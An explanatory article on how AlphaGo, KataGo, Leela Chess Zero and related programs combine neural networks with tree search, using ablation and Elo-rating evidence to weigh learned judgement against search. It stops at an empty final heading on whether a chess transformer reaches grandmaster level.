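# Learned concepts and search in AlphaGo and its successors: what experiments and strong players found

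## How these systems choose a move, and what would count as a learned concept

AlphaGo, AlphaZero, KataGo and Leela Chess Zero play board games better than any human. AlphaGo and KataGo play Go, Leela Chess Zero plays chess, and AlphaZero plays both, as well as shogi (Japanese chess). DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, built AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Independent programmers built the other two with the help of volunteers. All four combine a trained neural network with a search through possible continuations. Does their strength come from general concepts, like those a strong human player uses to see that a king is unsafe, or from calculating the right move?

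In older chess programs, the concepts were written in by programmers. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish, the computer chess champion of 2016, scored a position. Its programmers had given it a list of features, including material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety, and the program multiplied each by a weight and added up the results. A very fast search used these scores to choose a move. AlphaZero started from random play and was given only the rules, so if it has anything like a concept of king safety, that concept must have come from training and can't be found by reading the code.

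The same paper reports that AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. It calls this more selective search "arguably a more 'human-like' approach". The lower count suggests a similarity to human play but doesn't establish one. At the match pace of one minute a move, AlphaZero would still examine nearly five million positions before each move, far more than any grandmaster could. Learning more about how it chooses moves requires examining the program's internals.

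### The rules of Go

In Go, Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move once they are placed. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a chain, and the empty points next to a chain are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy chain captures the chain and removes it from the board.

A group of stones is alive if the opponent cannot capture it even by moving first. The usual way to live is to enclose two separate empty points, called eyes. To capture the group, the opponent would have to fill both eyes, but cannot fill either one first because the stone placed there would have no liberties. A group that can neither make two eyes nor escape is normally dead, even while its stones remain on the board. Under the rules described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), the paper that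 introduced KataGo, a player's score at the end of the game is the number of points they occupy or surround. Surrounded points are called territory. White, who moves second, typically receives 7.5 extra points, called komi.

Whether groups live or die greatly affects the score. A large group can stretch across half the board, so no single part of the board shows whether it is alive.

### Two networks and a search

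Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) estimate in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that a typical Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 35 and 80 for chess. No computer can follow every line to the end. A program can save work by considering fewer moves in each position, and by stopping each line early and estimating the result.

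A policy network takes a position and gives each legal move a probability of being the right one. A value network estimates from the position who will win. In the AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, these were separate networks. DeepMind trained the policy network on 30 million positions from games that people had played on KGS, an online Go server, until it predicted the human's move in 57% of test positions. It then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. The value network learned to predict the winner from another 30 million positions, each from a different game that the improved policy network played against itself.

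Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) puts the two estimates to work. The program builds a tree of positions with the current one at its root, and each pass through the tree is a visit. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how AlphaGo Zero, a later version, runs the search:

1. Select. From the root, follow the branches already in the tree, always taking the move with the highest score under a fixed rule, until the path leaves the tree.
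2. Expand. Add the new position to the tree and store the policy's probability for every legal move from it.
3. Evaluate. Take the value estimate for the new position.
4. Back up. Carry that estimate back along the path to the root. Every move on the path gains one visit, and its average value now includes the new estimate.
5. Play. When the visits or the time run out, choose a move at the root according to the visit counts. In serious games that means the most visited move.

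At the end of the search, the program picks the move with the most visits, because a move with one lucky estimate can have a high average, while a move with many visits has kept a high average under repeated testing. To evaluate a position, the AlphaGo of 2015 also played the game out to the end with a fast, crude policy and combined the result with the value network's estimate. AlphaGo Zero dropped these random playouts, so the name "Monte Carlo" is partly a leftover.

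The selection rule decides how the search divides its attention. In the form that Wu gives for KataGo, the search picks the move c with the highest

V(c) + 1.1 · P(c) · √(ΣN) / (1 + N(c))

V(c) is the average value found so far below that move, P(c) is the policy's probability for it, N(c) is the number of visits it has had, and ΣN is the total number of visits to all moves from the same position. The second term is a bonus for promising moves that the search has not yet tried much. It shrinks as the search visits a move more often.

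Suppose the search has made 100 visits from the current position. Move A has a policy probability of 0.5, an average value of 0.50 and 60 visits. Move B has a probability of only 0.01, but its single visit returned 0.60. (The other 39 visits went to other moves. The example treats V as a plain chance of winning, while in KataGo it is a broader measure of how good the outcome is.)

- Move A: 0.50 + 1.1 × 0.5 × 10 / 61 ≈ 0.59
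- Move B: 0.60 + 1.1 × 0.01 × 10 / 2 ≈ 0.655

The search next visits B, which the policy gave one chance in a hundred. If that visit returns 0.40, B's average drops to 0.50 and its score to about 0.54, and the search goes back to A. If the estimates for B stay at 0.60 instead, B gets roughly the next thirty visits (leaving the other moves aside) before A's bonus grows enough for the search to return to A. A search can therefore end on a move that looked wrong at first, as AlphaGo's did with move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016.

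Before its first visit, B has no average, so KataGo uses the average of the position above it, minus a penalty of up to 0.2. If that position averaged 0.50 and the moves already tried held 90% of the policy's probability, B would have started at about 0.31. A bonus of 0.11 would have raised its score to 0.42, still well below A's, and in an ordinary game B might have waited hundreds of visits to be tried. During training, KataGo removes the penalty at the root and mixes random noise into the probabilities so that unlikely moves get tried.

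The policy therefore strongly influences which moves the search examines. Wu notes that if every move had the same value, visits would be spread in proportion to the policy's probabilities. Search improves on the policy only where the value estimates below the moves differ, and only for moves it tries. This also explains a result in the 2016 AlphaGo paper. Without search, the policy network improved through self-play beat the one trained only on human games more than 80% of the time, but the human-trained network gave better results inside the full program. Silver and colleagues suggested that people choose from a wider range of promising moves, which suits a search better than a policy that concentrates on one move.

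### Training the network to imitate its own search

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. Its network started with random weights, and the program played against itself, using search to choose each move for both sides. Leela Zero, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero, saves only four things for each position in such games: the stones on the board over the last eight turns, the player to move, the result of the game as 1 or −1, and the search's visit counts for the 361 points of the board and for passing.

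Training then adjusts the network so that its policy comes closer to the visit counts and its value estimate comes closer to the result. In AlphaGo Zero, training minimises

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game and v is the network's estimate of it, so the first term measures how wrong the estimate was. In the second term, π is the share of search visits each move received, and p is the network's own probability for that move. This term is large when the network gives little probability to moves that the search visited often. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small, which guards against overfitting (its c is a different constant from the 1.1 above).

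The search then uses the retrained network. Because the network's first guesses are now better, the same number of simulations leads to better moves, which become the next round's training targets. DeepMind ran this loop for three days and 4.9 million games, with 1,600 simulations for each move. Silver and colleagues describe the retraining as projecting the search's stronger policy back into the network.

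The program's strength can't be divided cleanly between search and learning, because the network learns from earlier searches. Suppose a network early in training finds a good move only after a search of 1,600 visits, and a later network gives that move the highest probability without searching. The later network's preference comes from calculations that earlier versions did. Switching search off therefore measures only what search adds during play, not what it contributed to training. AlphaGo Zero's raw network, playing without search, still had an Elo rating of 3,055, close to that of the complete program that beat Fan Hui. Search also depends on learning, since every value it averages is the network's output.

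Imitation alone also doesn't show what the network has learned. Almost none of the middle-game positions in a new game came up in training, so a stored list of past searches would be of little use. The network has to predict how a search would turn out from features that the new position shares with old ones. Those features could be general, such as whether a group is alive, or they could be a very large stock of local patterns that happen to correlate with winning. Either would lower the error that training minimises.

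### The versions

The programs in this family differ in ways that matter for what one can call learned.

| System | Human games in training | Networks | Hand-written game features in the input | Code and networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | yes | two | yes | closed |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | yes | two | yes | closed |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | yes, as a starting point | one | yes | closed |
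| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | none | one | none | closed |
| AlphaZero (2017) | none | one for each game | none | closed |
| Leela Zero | none | one | none | open |
| Leela Chess Zero | none | one | none | open |
| KataGo (2019) | none in its main training | one | yes | open |

AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee are named after the players they beat, Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. "One network" means a shared body with two outputs, one for the policy and one for the value. Wu notes that, as well as self-play games, Leela Zero at various points used training data from the stronger networks of ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* page says that Gary Linscott, a co-author of Stockfish, began that program as an adaptation of Leela Zero to chess.

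The 2015 AlphaGo's input included hand-written features, such as how many liberties each chain had and whether a move would work as a ladder, a forced zigzag chase whose result depends on stones far across the board. KataGo, like AlphaGo Zero, starts from random play, but its input includes liberties, ladders and areas that are certainly safe. Wu also trained it to predict who will own each point at the end of the game and the winning margin. Finding a representation of territory inside KataGo would therefore be less remarkable than finding one inside AlphaGo Zero, which received only the stones, the recent moves and the colour to play. The extra features and predictions speed up learning but are not essential. In two-day comparison runs, KataGo needed about 1.55 times as much self-play to reach the same strength without the game-specific features and two small shortcuts for finishing games,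 and about 1.65 times as much without the ownership and score predictions.

AlphaZero used the same method for chess, shogi and Go, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for shogi or chess cannot play Go well. Any concepts these networks hold are specific to the game they were trained on.

KataGo has also changed since 2019, so results for one of its networks may not hold for another. According to the project's training site, KataGo switched from tree search to graph search in 2022, and its self-play moved to transformer networks, the architecture behind large language models, in August 2026. The current training run has produced more than 106 million games. In July 2024, the project also released a separate network that learned from human games to predict the moves of players of different ranks.

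### Elo ratings and dan ranks

Most of the evidence about search and learning comes as differences in Elo rating. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, the expected score of A against B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Under the Elo formula, players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%. A player rated 200 points higher than the opponent has an expected score of about 76%, and one rated 400 points higher has about 91%. AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 and AlphaGo Master 4,858, a gap of 327 points, so AlphaGo Zero's expected score was about 87%. It won 89 of the 100 games in their match, although DeepMind had computed the ratings from much faster games.

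Go players also use ranks. Learners hold kyu ranks, which count down to 1 kyu as they improve, and stronger amateurs hold dan ranks, which count up from 1. Professionals have a separate dan scale that goes up to 9, and a professional 1 dan is much stronger than an amateur 1 dan. The 2016 AlphaGo paper equates a gap of one amateur dan on KGS with roughly 230 Elo points, or a 79% chance of winning for the stronger player. Fan Hui, a professional 2 dan, had a rating of 2,908 at the time. When two players differ greatly in strength, the weaker one can start the game with extra stones on the board, called handicap stones. The single-machine AlphaGo gave four handicap stones to Crazy Stone, one of the strongest commercial programs of the day, and still won 77% of the games.

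A rating only summarises results against a particular set of opponents. Programs that play mostly against their own earlier versions tend to get ratings that are too high, so DeepMind added the matches with Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to its calculation. KataGo's developers warn that their ratings may be mildly inflated because their networks play only one another. In top-level chess, frequent draws compress rating differences. A gap of 300 points within one experiment is informative, but the same rating of 3,000 in two papers may describe quite different strengths. KataGo's developers also estimate that doubling the program's speed, and with it the number of visits in a given time, may add 150 to 250 points.

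### What would count as a concept

The AlphaGo Zero paper claims a "sophisticated understanding of Go concepts", including life and death, influence and territory. Silver and colleagues based this on games the program played at different stages of training. Those games are weak evidence of what the network itself had learned, because search helped choose every move. A program can save a group because its network represents the danger to the group, or because the search found, within a few hundred visits, that every other move loses. Saying that a network has a concept can mean one or more of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

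One claim is that a researcher can read the property from the network's internal activity. To test this, the researcher collects thousands of positions, labels each one (say, by whether Black's largest group is alive), records the activity in some layer of the network, and trains a small model, called a probe, to predict the label from that activity. The probe has to be small because the board position determines the answer, and a powerful enough probe could work it out from the stones without any help from the network. Even if a small probe succeeds, later parts of the network may not use the information it found.

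To show that the network also uses the property to choose moves or judge positions, a researcher has to change the network's activity and observe the effect. In activation patching, the researcher replaces part of the network's activity in one position with activity from another position and checks how the output changes. If activity from a position where the group is dead makes the value estimate fall as though the group had died, that activity contributes to the network's evaluation. An internal quantity that stands for a general property and that the network uses in this way is a high-level representation.

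The remaining claim is that the internal quantity still tracks the concept in unfamiliar positions. A person who understands why two eyes make a group safe can apply the idea to a new shape or a board of a different size. A network could have and use an internal quantity that tracks "alive" in all the positions that usually come up, but responds to some other feature that accompanies life in normal games. Probes and patching on ordinary positions would not expose this, so researchers have to find positions where a group has that feature but isn't alive, or the reverse.

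The evidence on how well KataGo's networks generalise is mixed. Wu trained the original ones on boards from 9 to 19 lines wide. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, the official networks "start to behave nonsensically" on boards with sides in the 30s. The rules for capture and life are the same on those boards, so a network that had learned them exactly could still apply them, but a much larger board also requires judgements of scale and distance far outside the network's training. The page also describes a network whose training stopped at boards of 15 lines. Its developers expect it to be weak for a Go program on the full 19-line board, but possibly very strong compared with human amateurs.

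A network's depth matters as well as its training. Each layer of a convolutional network passes information only a short way across the board. The developers warn on the page that one very small network, with six blocks of layers, has too few to take in the whole board at once. It may be unusually weak when very large groups are at stake, a kind of position that they say already gives Go networks trouble in general. Such a network could represent the life of a small corner group correctly and still fail on a chain that runs from one side of the board to the other, because no part of the network receives information about the whole chain. A network can therefore misjudge a position because it has learned the wrong idea of what makes a group live, or because it can't apply the right idea over that distance.

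## Go networks playing with search switched off

With search switched off, a Go program evaluates the current position once and plays the move its policy network rates most probable. It doesn't examine any later positions, so all its strength comes from training. The value network isn't used, because choosing a move by value would mean evaluating the position after each possible move, which is already a one-move search. Results for a raw network therefore measure only what its policy has learned.

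### Predicting human moves

Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a 12-layer network to predict human players' moves, using 27.4 million positions from games on the KGS server. The network had no value output and played no games during training. It predicted the player's move in 55% of positions from games it had not seen. Aja Huang, one of the researchers and a 6-dan player, tried the same task on a random sample of positions and got 52% right, with a standard error of about six percentage points.

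The researchers then had networks of different sizes play GnuGo, an older search program ranked at about 5 kyu on KGS. (A layer's filters are the separate patterns it can respond to.)

| Network | Human moves predicted | Games won against GnuGo |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 16 filters | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 layers, 128 filters | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 layers, 128 filters | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 10 layers, 128 filters | 54.5% | 94.7% |
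| 12 layers, 128 filters | 55.2% | 97.2% |

Networks that predicted moves slightly better played much better. The network that predicted 48% of moves correctly lost 38 of every 100 games to GnuGo, while the one that predicted 55% lost 3. A player makes 70 or more moves in a game and one bad mistake can lose it, so a slightly lower rate of mistakes makes a large difference.

However, a network that predicts moves more accurately does not always play better. Clark and Storkey independently built a similar network that predicted only 44% of moves but beat GnuGo in 86% of games, about as often as the network in the table that predicted 51%. They deliberately left out the number of turns since each stone was played, an input that helps with prediction but that they thought would hurt the network's play.

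The 12-layer network did less well against programs with a stronger search. It won 47% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program, when Pachi simulated 10,000 games before each move, visiting about two million positions. When Pachi simulated 100,000 games, the network won 11%. Pachi was ranked 2 amateur dan on KGS at that setting, so the network was weaker than 2 dan even though it matched a 6-dan player at guessing moves. A prediction score counts every wrong guess the same, whether the network's move was as good as the one actually played or would have lost the game.

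Maddison and colleagues also gave the network the rank of the player whose move it was predicting, and during play they could set this input to any rank. The network won 68% of its games against a fixed 10-layer opponent when the rank was set to 9 dan, and 49% when it was set to 1 dan. It had therefore learned to distinguish some of the moves typical of strong players from those typical of weaker ones.

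Adding search improved play, but not by much for the computation it took. With 100,000 simulated games per move, the network with search beat the network without it in 87% of games, a gap of about 325 Elo points. With 10,000 simulated games per move, it won 68%. The program did not yet have a value network, and its search judged positions by playing them out with very simple rules.

### Taking AlphaGo apart

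The policy network in the 2015 AlphaGo predicted human moves with 57.0% accuracy, only slightly better than its predecessor. Self-play training then improved its play without search far more. In the 2016 AlphaGo paper, Silver and colleagues report that the resulting network, using no search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

Google Research's 2016 blog post *AlphaGo* described the raw network as able to "defeat state-of-the-art Go programs that build enormous search trees". This was true of Pachi, the strongest open-source program of the time, but the best commercial programs were much stronger. Crazy Stone lost only 8% of its games to the raw network trained on human moves. A version that beat that network 80% of the time would still not have been an obvious favourite against Crazy Stone.

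Silver and colleagues also removed AlphaGo's parts one at a time and rated each reduced version. When they removed the policy network, a much simpler policy based on hand-written features guided the search instead. "Rollouts" are AlphaGo's fast playouts to the end of the game.

| Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Search | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | 2,890 |
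| yes | no | yes | yes | 2,416 |
| yes | yes | no | yes | 2,177 |
| no | yes | yes | yes | 2,077 |
| no | yes | no | yes | 1,655 |
| yes | no | no | no | 1,517 |
| no | no | yes | yes | 1,457 |

The raw policy network had an Elo rating of 1,517, which was 1,373 points below the complete single-machine program. By the Elo formula, it would score about 4 points in 10,000 games against that program. The version that searched without either network was rated lower still, at 1,457. It had the same five seconds a move and built a tree of simulated games, but it lost 78% of its direct games against the raw policy network, which evaluated each position once.

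The contributions of the parts are not additive. Removing the policy network from the complete program lowered its rating by 813 points, removing the rollouts lowered it by 713, and removing the value network lowered it by 474. Adding the policy network raised the rating by 959 points when the program had only rollouts, and by 522 when it had only the value network. The policy network's contribution can't be given as a single number because it depends on how well the search can judge the positions that the policy suggests.

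An Elo rating combines results against many opponents into one number, so it can badly mispredict games between two programs that work very differently. The version with the value network and rollouts but no policy network was rated 560 points above the raw policy network, which implies that it would score 96% against that network. In their actual games it scored 52%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 67%. Against Crazy Stone, however, it won 80% of its games, while the raw policy network won 8%.

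A network that plays better without search can make the complete program worse. Silver and colleagues tested a larger network that evaluated each position in all eight rotations and reflections and averaged the results. It won 69% of its games against AlphaGo's ordinary policy network when both played without search. Inside AlphaGo it won only 5%, because each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of 5 and the search could evaluate far fewer positions.

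### AlphaGo Zero's raw network

Two years later, after 40 days of self-play, AlphaGo Zero's larger network was rated 3,055 without search. That is 165 points above the single-machine AlphaGo of 2015 with search, and about 1,500 above the raw policy network in the table.

Silver and colleagues obtained this figure from a tournament in which the programs with search had five seconds a move. The Elo formula turns the gaps into expected scores for the raw network:

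| Opponent | Rating | Gap | Expected score of the raw network |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 | 2,130 | about 5 points in a million games |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 1,803 | about 3 points in 100,000 games |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 684 | about 2% |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | 89 | about 37% |

For the first row, 10^(2130/400) is about 211,000, so the raw network's expected score against the complete program is 1 in 211,001, or 0.0000047. The formula printed in the AlphaGo Zero paper has e where the standard one has 10, which would make the expected score 1 in 206. The printed version must be a mistake, because the paper also equates a 200-point gap with a 75% chance of winning. The standard formula gives 76% for that gap, while the printed one gives 62%.

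The figure in the first row comes from chaining results against opponents of intermediate strength, and no one could check it directly by playing games. The mismatches inside the 2015 AlphaGo show how inaccurate such a chain can be. Still, the figure establishes that the raw network has practically no chance against the same network with five seconds of search.

DeepMind linked its rating scale to human play by starting from Fan Hui's professional rating of 2,908. For the 2016 paper, Silver and colleagues added his five formal and five faster informal games against AlphaGo to the tournament results, ignoring the difference in time limits. AlphaGo won the formal games 5–0 and the informal ones 3–2. For AlphaGo Zero, they kept the ratings of AlphaGo Fan and three older programs fixed at their earlier values and included AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. The scale runs from beginner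 programs to 5,185, but only two professionals and about fifteen games connect it to human play.

The raw network's rating of 3,055 came from a tournament between programs, so it may not predict how the network would score against people. Taken at face value, the rating would make the network a 70% favourite against the Fan Hui of 2015. But a person can notice a weakness in one game and aim for it in the next, while a fixed network keeps making the same mistake. People also play better with more time, which makes no difference to a raw network.

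Self-play also weakened the link between a network's strength without search and its ability to predict human moves. On a collection of professional games, AlphaGo Zero's 40-block network picked the professional's move 51.3% of the time. A smaller network with the same kind of architecture, which DeepMind had trained on human games for comparison, did so 54.3% of the time. But AlphaGo Zero's value output was better at predicting who had won those games, with a mean squared error of 0.180, compared with 0.207 for the smaller network.

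### Can people beat a raw network?

According to one report, human Go players could not beat the system with search disabled. The report is second-hand and doesn't give the players' names, the version of the network, the time limits or the number of games. The closest thing to a first-hand account is in *Alpha Go*, an unsigned web article, which quotes DeepMind researcher Thore Graepel as saying, "Everyone knew me as the guy who lost against the neural network." According to the article, his new colleagues had him play the network they had been training on his first day. He was ranked 1 dan and had easily beaten other Go programs.

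That is only one game, and Graepel was an amateur 1 dan, so even an early network should have been the favourite. The *AlphaGo tutorial slides* rate the raw network that had improved through self-play at about 3 amateur dan. The version trained only on human games lost to it four times in five, a gap of roughly one dan. That would make the weaker network about 2 dan, which agrees with its 55% score against Pachi. If Graepel faced a network of about that strength, he would have lost about four games in five.

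Estimates for later networks are higher but don't agree. In online discussions among people who follow computer Go, a first estimate of about 3 dan amateur rose to 4 to 6 dan once they considered larger networks. The top of that range is still slightly below professional level. In the Go forum thread *New android app "BadukAI"*, akigo discussed a bot that chooses its moves from a single playout of an older KataGo network. Existing calibration covered the bot's ranks up to 4 dan. Beyond that, akigo expected little improvement with the 15-block network and perhaps some with the 20-block one, but "9-dan will not be reached".

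FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation, says on its website *Adversarial policies in Go* that a much larger KataGo network playing without search is as strong as a top-100 European professional. The evidence comes from *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023), which reports how KataGo bots without search ranked on the KGS Go server. Three of these bots ranked 31st, 32nd and 35th. The people above them on KGS included Fredrik Blomback and Dominik Boviz, who were 25th and 39th in the European Go Federation's ranking. Lukas Podpera, 10th in Europe, was below the bots at 53rd on KGS.

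These bots' games are the best public record of raw networks playing people. Wang and colleagues caution that players concentrate less on KGS than in a tournament, that some people may cheat by consulting a program, and that a person can play the same bot repeatedly until they find what works. Weaker concentration would make the bots look stronger than they are, while cheating and repeated play would make them look weaker. Even so, the ranking suggests that people could beat the raw networks, since a bot that never lost to people would not have ranked below several of them.

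Whether a player can beat a raw network depends on the player's strength. If one amateur dan is worth 230 rating points, a player three dan weaker than a network would win about one game in 54, and would lose twelve games in a row about 80% of the time. That player could truthfully report never having won. A strong professional might win most games against the same network, and both results would be consistent with the network's rating.

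### KataGo with one evaluation, and with a few more

Wang and colleagues also estimated the strength of the same KataGo network, which they call Latest, from matches between programs. It was the strongest network available when they did the work.

1. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's program, had won all 20 of its games against four professionals in the world's top 30. Wang and colleagues assumed that, at 80,000 visits a move, it would win at least 90% of its games against the strongest human, who was then rated 3,845. That put it at 4,245 or more.
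2. A later version of ELF OpenGo was about 150 points stronger, which gives 4,395.
3. The best network from KataGo's original paper was slightly stronger than that version when both used 1,600 visits. They assumed that it would also reach 4,395 at 80,000.
4. Latest without search won 27 of 3,200 games against this older KataGo network at 1,600 visits, which puts it about 823 points behind.
5. Going from 1,600 to 80,000 visits adds about 834 points to the older network.
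6. Latest without search is therefore about 1,657 points below 4,395, at roughly 2,738.

The paper describes this as the level of a weak professional, but elsewhere calls the raw network "competitive with top professionals", which its own estimate doesn't support. By that estimate, the network would score about 2 points in a thousand games against a player rated 3,845. It would score only about 20% even against the leading European professional, Ilya Shikshin, who was rated 2,979.

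The estimate could easily be off by a few hundred points. The researchers point out that a 20–0 record is statistically compatible with a true win rate as low as 83%, and starting from that figure would lower every later step by about 120 points. If ELF OpenGo was stronger than they assumed, the estimate would rise. AlphaGo Zero's raw network, at 3,055, is rated 317 points above KataGo's, even though KataGo's had more training and several years of better methods. Wang and colleagues warn that the scales are not directly comparable and expect the newer KataGo networks to be, if anything, stronger. The gap is probably due more to differences between the scales than to differences between the networks.

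The measured gains from a little search don't depend on that conversion to human ratings. With eight playouts a move (KataGo's term for the new visits it adds at each turn), Latest gained about 325 points over playing without search, which would put it among the world's top 500 players. Wang and colleagues consider it superhuman beyond 128 playouts. With 512, its gain over playing without search was 1,762 points and its estimated rating was 4,500.

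Eight playouts thus strengthened KataGo about as much as 100,000 simulated games per move had strengthened the network of Maddison and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the two programs started from very different levels of play. A clear reason for the difference is that each KataGo playout uses a strong value network's evaluation, whereas the earlier search relied on the results of games finished by crude rules.

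A weaker network needs more search to reach the same level. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* also describes a transformer-based Go program that the group trained for its own experiments. The group estimates its rating at 3,877 with 32,768 visits, comparable to the strongest professionals. At 65,536 visits, it beat the 7-dan professional Yilun Yang and won one of two games against Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional. Latest passed the top human rating with a few hundred playouts at most, so the transformer program needed roughly a hundred times as much search to reach a similar level.

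KataGo's networks have improved since that work, but it is unclear how much they have improved without search. KataGo's training site rates networks only with search on, using more than two million games in which each side used several hundred playouts a move. The site's strongest rated network in autumn 2026 is also a transformer, and the developers suspect that training problems are still holding it back.

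To match the top human rating of 2022, a raw network would need a rating about 1,100 points higher than Latest's. Wang and colleagues found that the ratings of different KataGo networks rise in roughly parallel lines as visits increase, so a network that is much stronger at 500 visits should also be much stronger at one. A superhuman raw network is therefore conceivable, but games between programs can't establish that a network has reached that level. That would require a long match between a one-visit bot and top professionals, preferably with a chance for the professionals to study the bot beforehand.

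A program can also earn a high rating against other programs through narrow skills. One small network that KataGo has offered for download since September 2025 may compete with much larger, older ones. Its developers warn that it seems to have been tuned for games against superhuman opponents, and that it may play poor moves when it is behind or in an unfamiliar situation. A person could exploit these weaknesses. Researchers have built programs that exploit the full-size networks in a similar way, using positions that the networks misjudge.

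### Two readings of the gap

Some researchers think the gap of 2,130 points shows that search is essential. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in 2018 that DeepMind had overstated how much AlphaGo Zero learned from nothing, because its programmers had built in the tree search. Noam Brown, who co-created the superhuman poker program Libratus, has pointed to the same ratings, in which the raw network is weaker than the best human players and the program with search is far stronger. The KataGo measurements support Brown's point, since the same network goes from weak professional to superhuman at around a hundred playouts.

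The reply is that a network needs rich learned judgement to play near professional level from one evaluation per move. It has to get through a whole game of unfamiliar positions without a disastrous mistake. Earlier programs could not play as well, even when they searched millions of positions per move. Search also adds little when it relies on poor judgements. AlphaGo's search was rated only 1,457 when it ran without either network.

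Better networks have also brought gains comparable to those from search. For the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same self-play games and tested each with the same search and five seconds a move. Moving from AlphaGo Lee's design to AlphaGo Zero's raised the rating by about 1,200 points. Just over half of that came from switching to a residual network, in which each block of layers adds its result to its input. The other roughly 600 points came from having one network both choose moves and predict winners. Silver and colleagues attribute this second gain partly to faster evaluation, but more to the network having to learn a representation that serves both tasks. AlphaGo Zero's final rating was 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee's, although it used only 4 of Google's specialised processors and AlphaGo Lee used 48. By comparison, running the same search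 on more hardware in 2015, going from 8 graphics processors on one machine to 176 across many, raised AlphaGo's rating by only 250 points.

Elo ratings can't show what percentage of AlphaGo Zero's strength comes from its network, because the scale has no natural zero. The raw network covers 55% of the Elo gap between GnuGo (431) and the complete program, but 6% of the gap between Fan Hui (2,908) and the complete program. The network provides nearly all the strength needed to beat a club player, while search makes the difference against the world's best player. The search still relies on the network's output at every step.

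The raw network's rating also can't show how the network judges positions. The network could rely on general concepts such as whether a group is alive, on a large number of local patterns, or on internal calculation. AlphaGo Zero's larger network passes each position through 79 layers before it produces a move or a value, which leaves room for several steps of calculation within a single evaluation. A program with its search switched off may therefore still be looking ahead.

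## Chess and Hex: how far training can replace search

DeepMind and KataGo's developers trained their Go networks to guide a search, and tested them without search only as a side experiment. In chess, several groups have trained networks specifically to play without search, using the output of a search program as training data. An experiment with the board game Hex measured how much extra training replaces a given amount of search.

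### Stockfish as the teacher

At Google DeepMind, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network to predict Stockfish's evaluations. The paper's original title was "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search". The researchers took 10 million games that people had played on Lichess, a free chess server, and kept each distinct position once, which left about 530 million. For every legal move in each position, they ran Stockfish 16 for 50 milliseconds and recorded its score. Stockfish gives scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and the researchers converted them to a chance of winning:

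win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

An advantage of one pawn becomes a 59% chance of winning, and an advantage of three pawns becomes 75%. The resulting dataset has 15.3 billion labelled moves, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years to produce.

The largest network was a transformer with 270 million parameters in 16 layers. It takes a position and one candidate move, and outputs a probability for each of 128 equal ranges of win percentage. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for every legal move, uses these probabilities to calculate each move's expected win percentage, and plays the move with the highest. It never examines the opponent's replies. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so the program runs the network about 30 times per turn, while a raw policy network in Go runs once.

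As in Go, memorizing positions can't explain how well the network plays, because only 1.3% of the starting positions in the test puzzles occurred in the training data.

Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament between their networks, Stockfish, and two self-play programs with and without search. "By value" means evaluating the position after each legal move and choosing the move with the best evaluation.

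| Program | Policy network alone | By value, no search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (2020 version) | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (T82 network) | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| DeepMind's 270M transformer | – | 2,299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, as used for the labels | – | – | 2,711 |

AlphaZero and Leela used 400 simulations a move when searching. The transformer finished 412 Elo points below its teacher, Stockfish, so by the Elo formula it would score about 9% against Stockfish. It was 307 points stronger than AlphaZero's network choosing moves by value, but it had ten times as many parameters, and DeepMind had built AlphaZero's network to run quickly inside a search. The comparison therefore doesn't show that learning from Stockfish works better than self-play.

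The transformer did better on puzzles. Ruoss and colleagues used 10,000 Lichess puzzles and counted one as solved only if every move matched the solution. The transformer solved 95.4%, and AlphaZero with search solved 95.6%. Without search, AlphaZero's network solved 82.0% when it chose moves by value and 56.1% when it used only its policy. Stockfish, the transformer's teacher, solved 99.8%.

More search in the labels would probably not have closed the gap. Small networks trained on labels from searches of 50, 100, 200 and 500 milliseconds solved 84.0%, 85.4%, 84.3% and 83.3% of a smaller puzzle set. Ten times as much search per label made no clear difference, which suggests that the network's capacity was the limit at that size.

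The content of the labels matters more. With equal numbers of training examples, a network that learned only which move Stockfish preferred was about 250 points weaker than networks that learned Stockfish's evaluations. Ruoss and colleagues think this is mainly because a best move carries less information than a score. The networks that learned evaluations also had the advantage of making about 30 evaluations per turn.

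### Is it grandmaster level?

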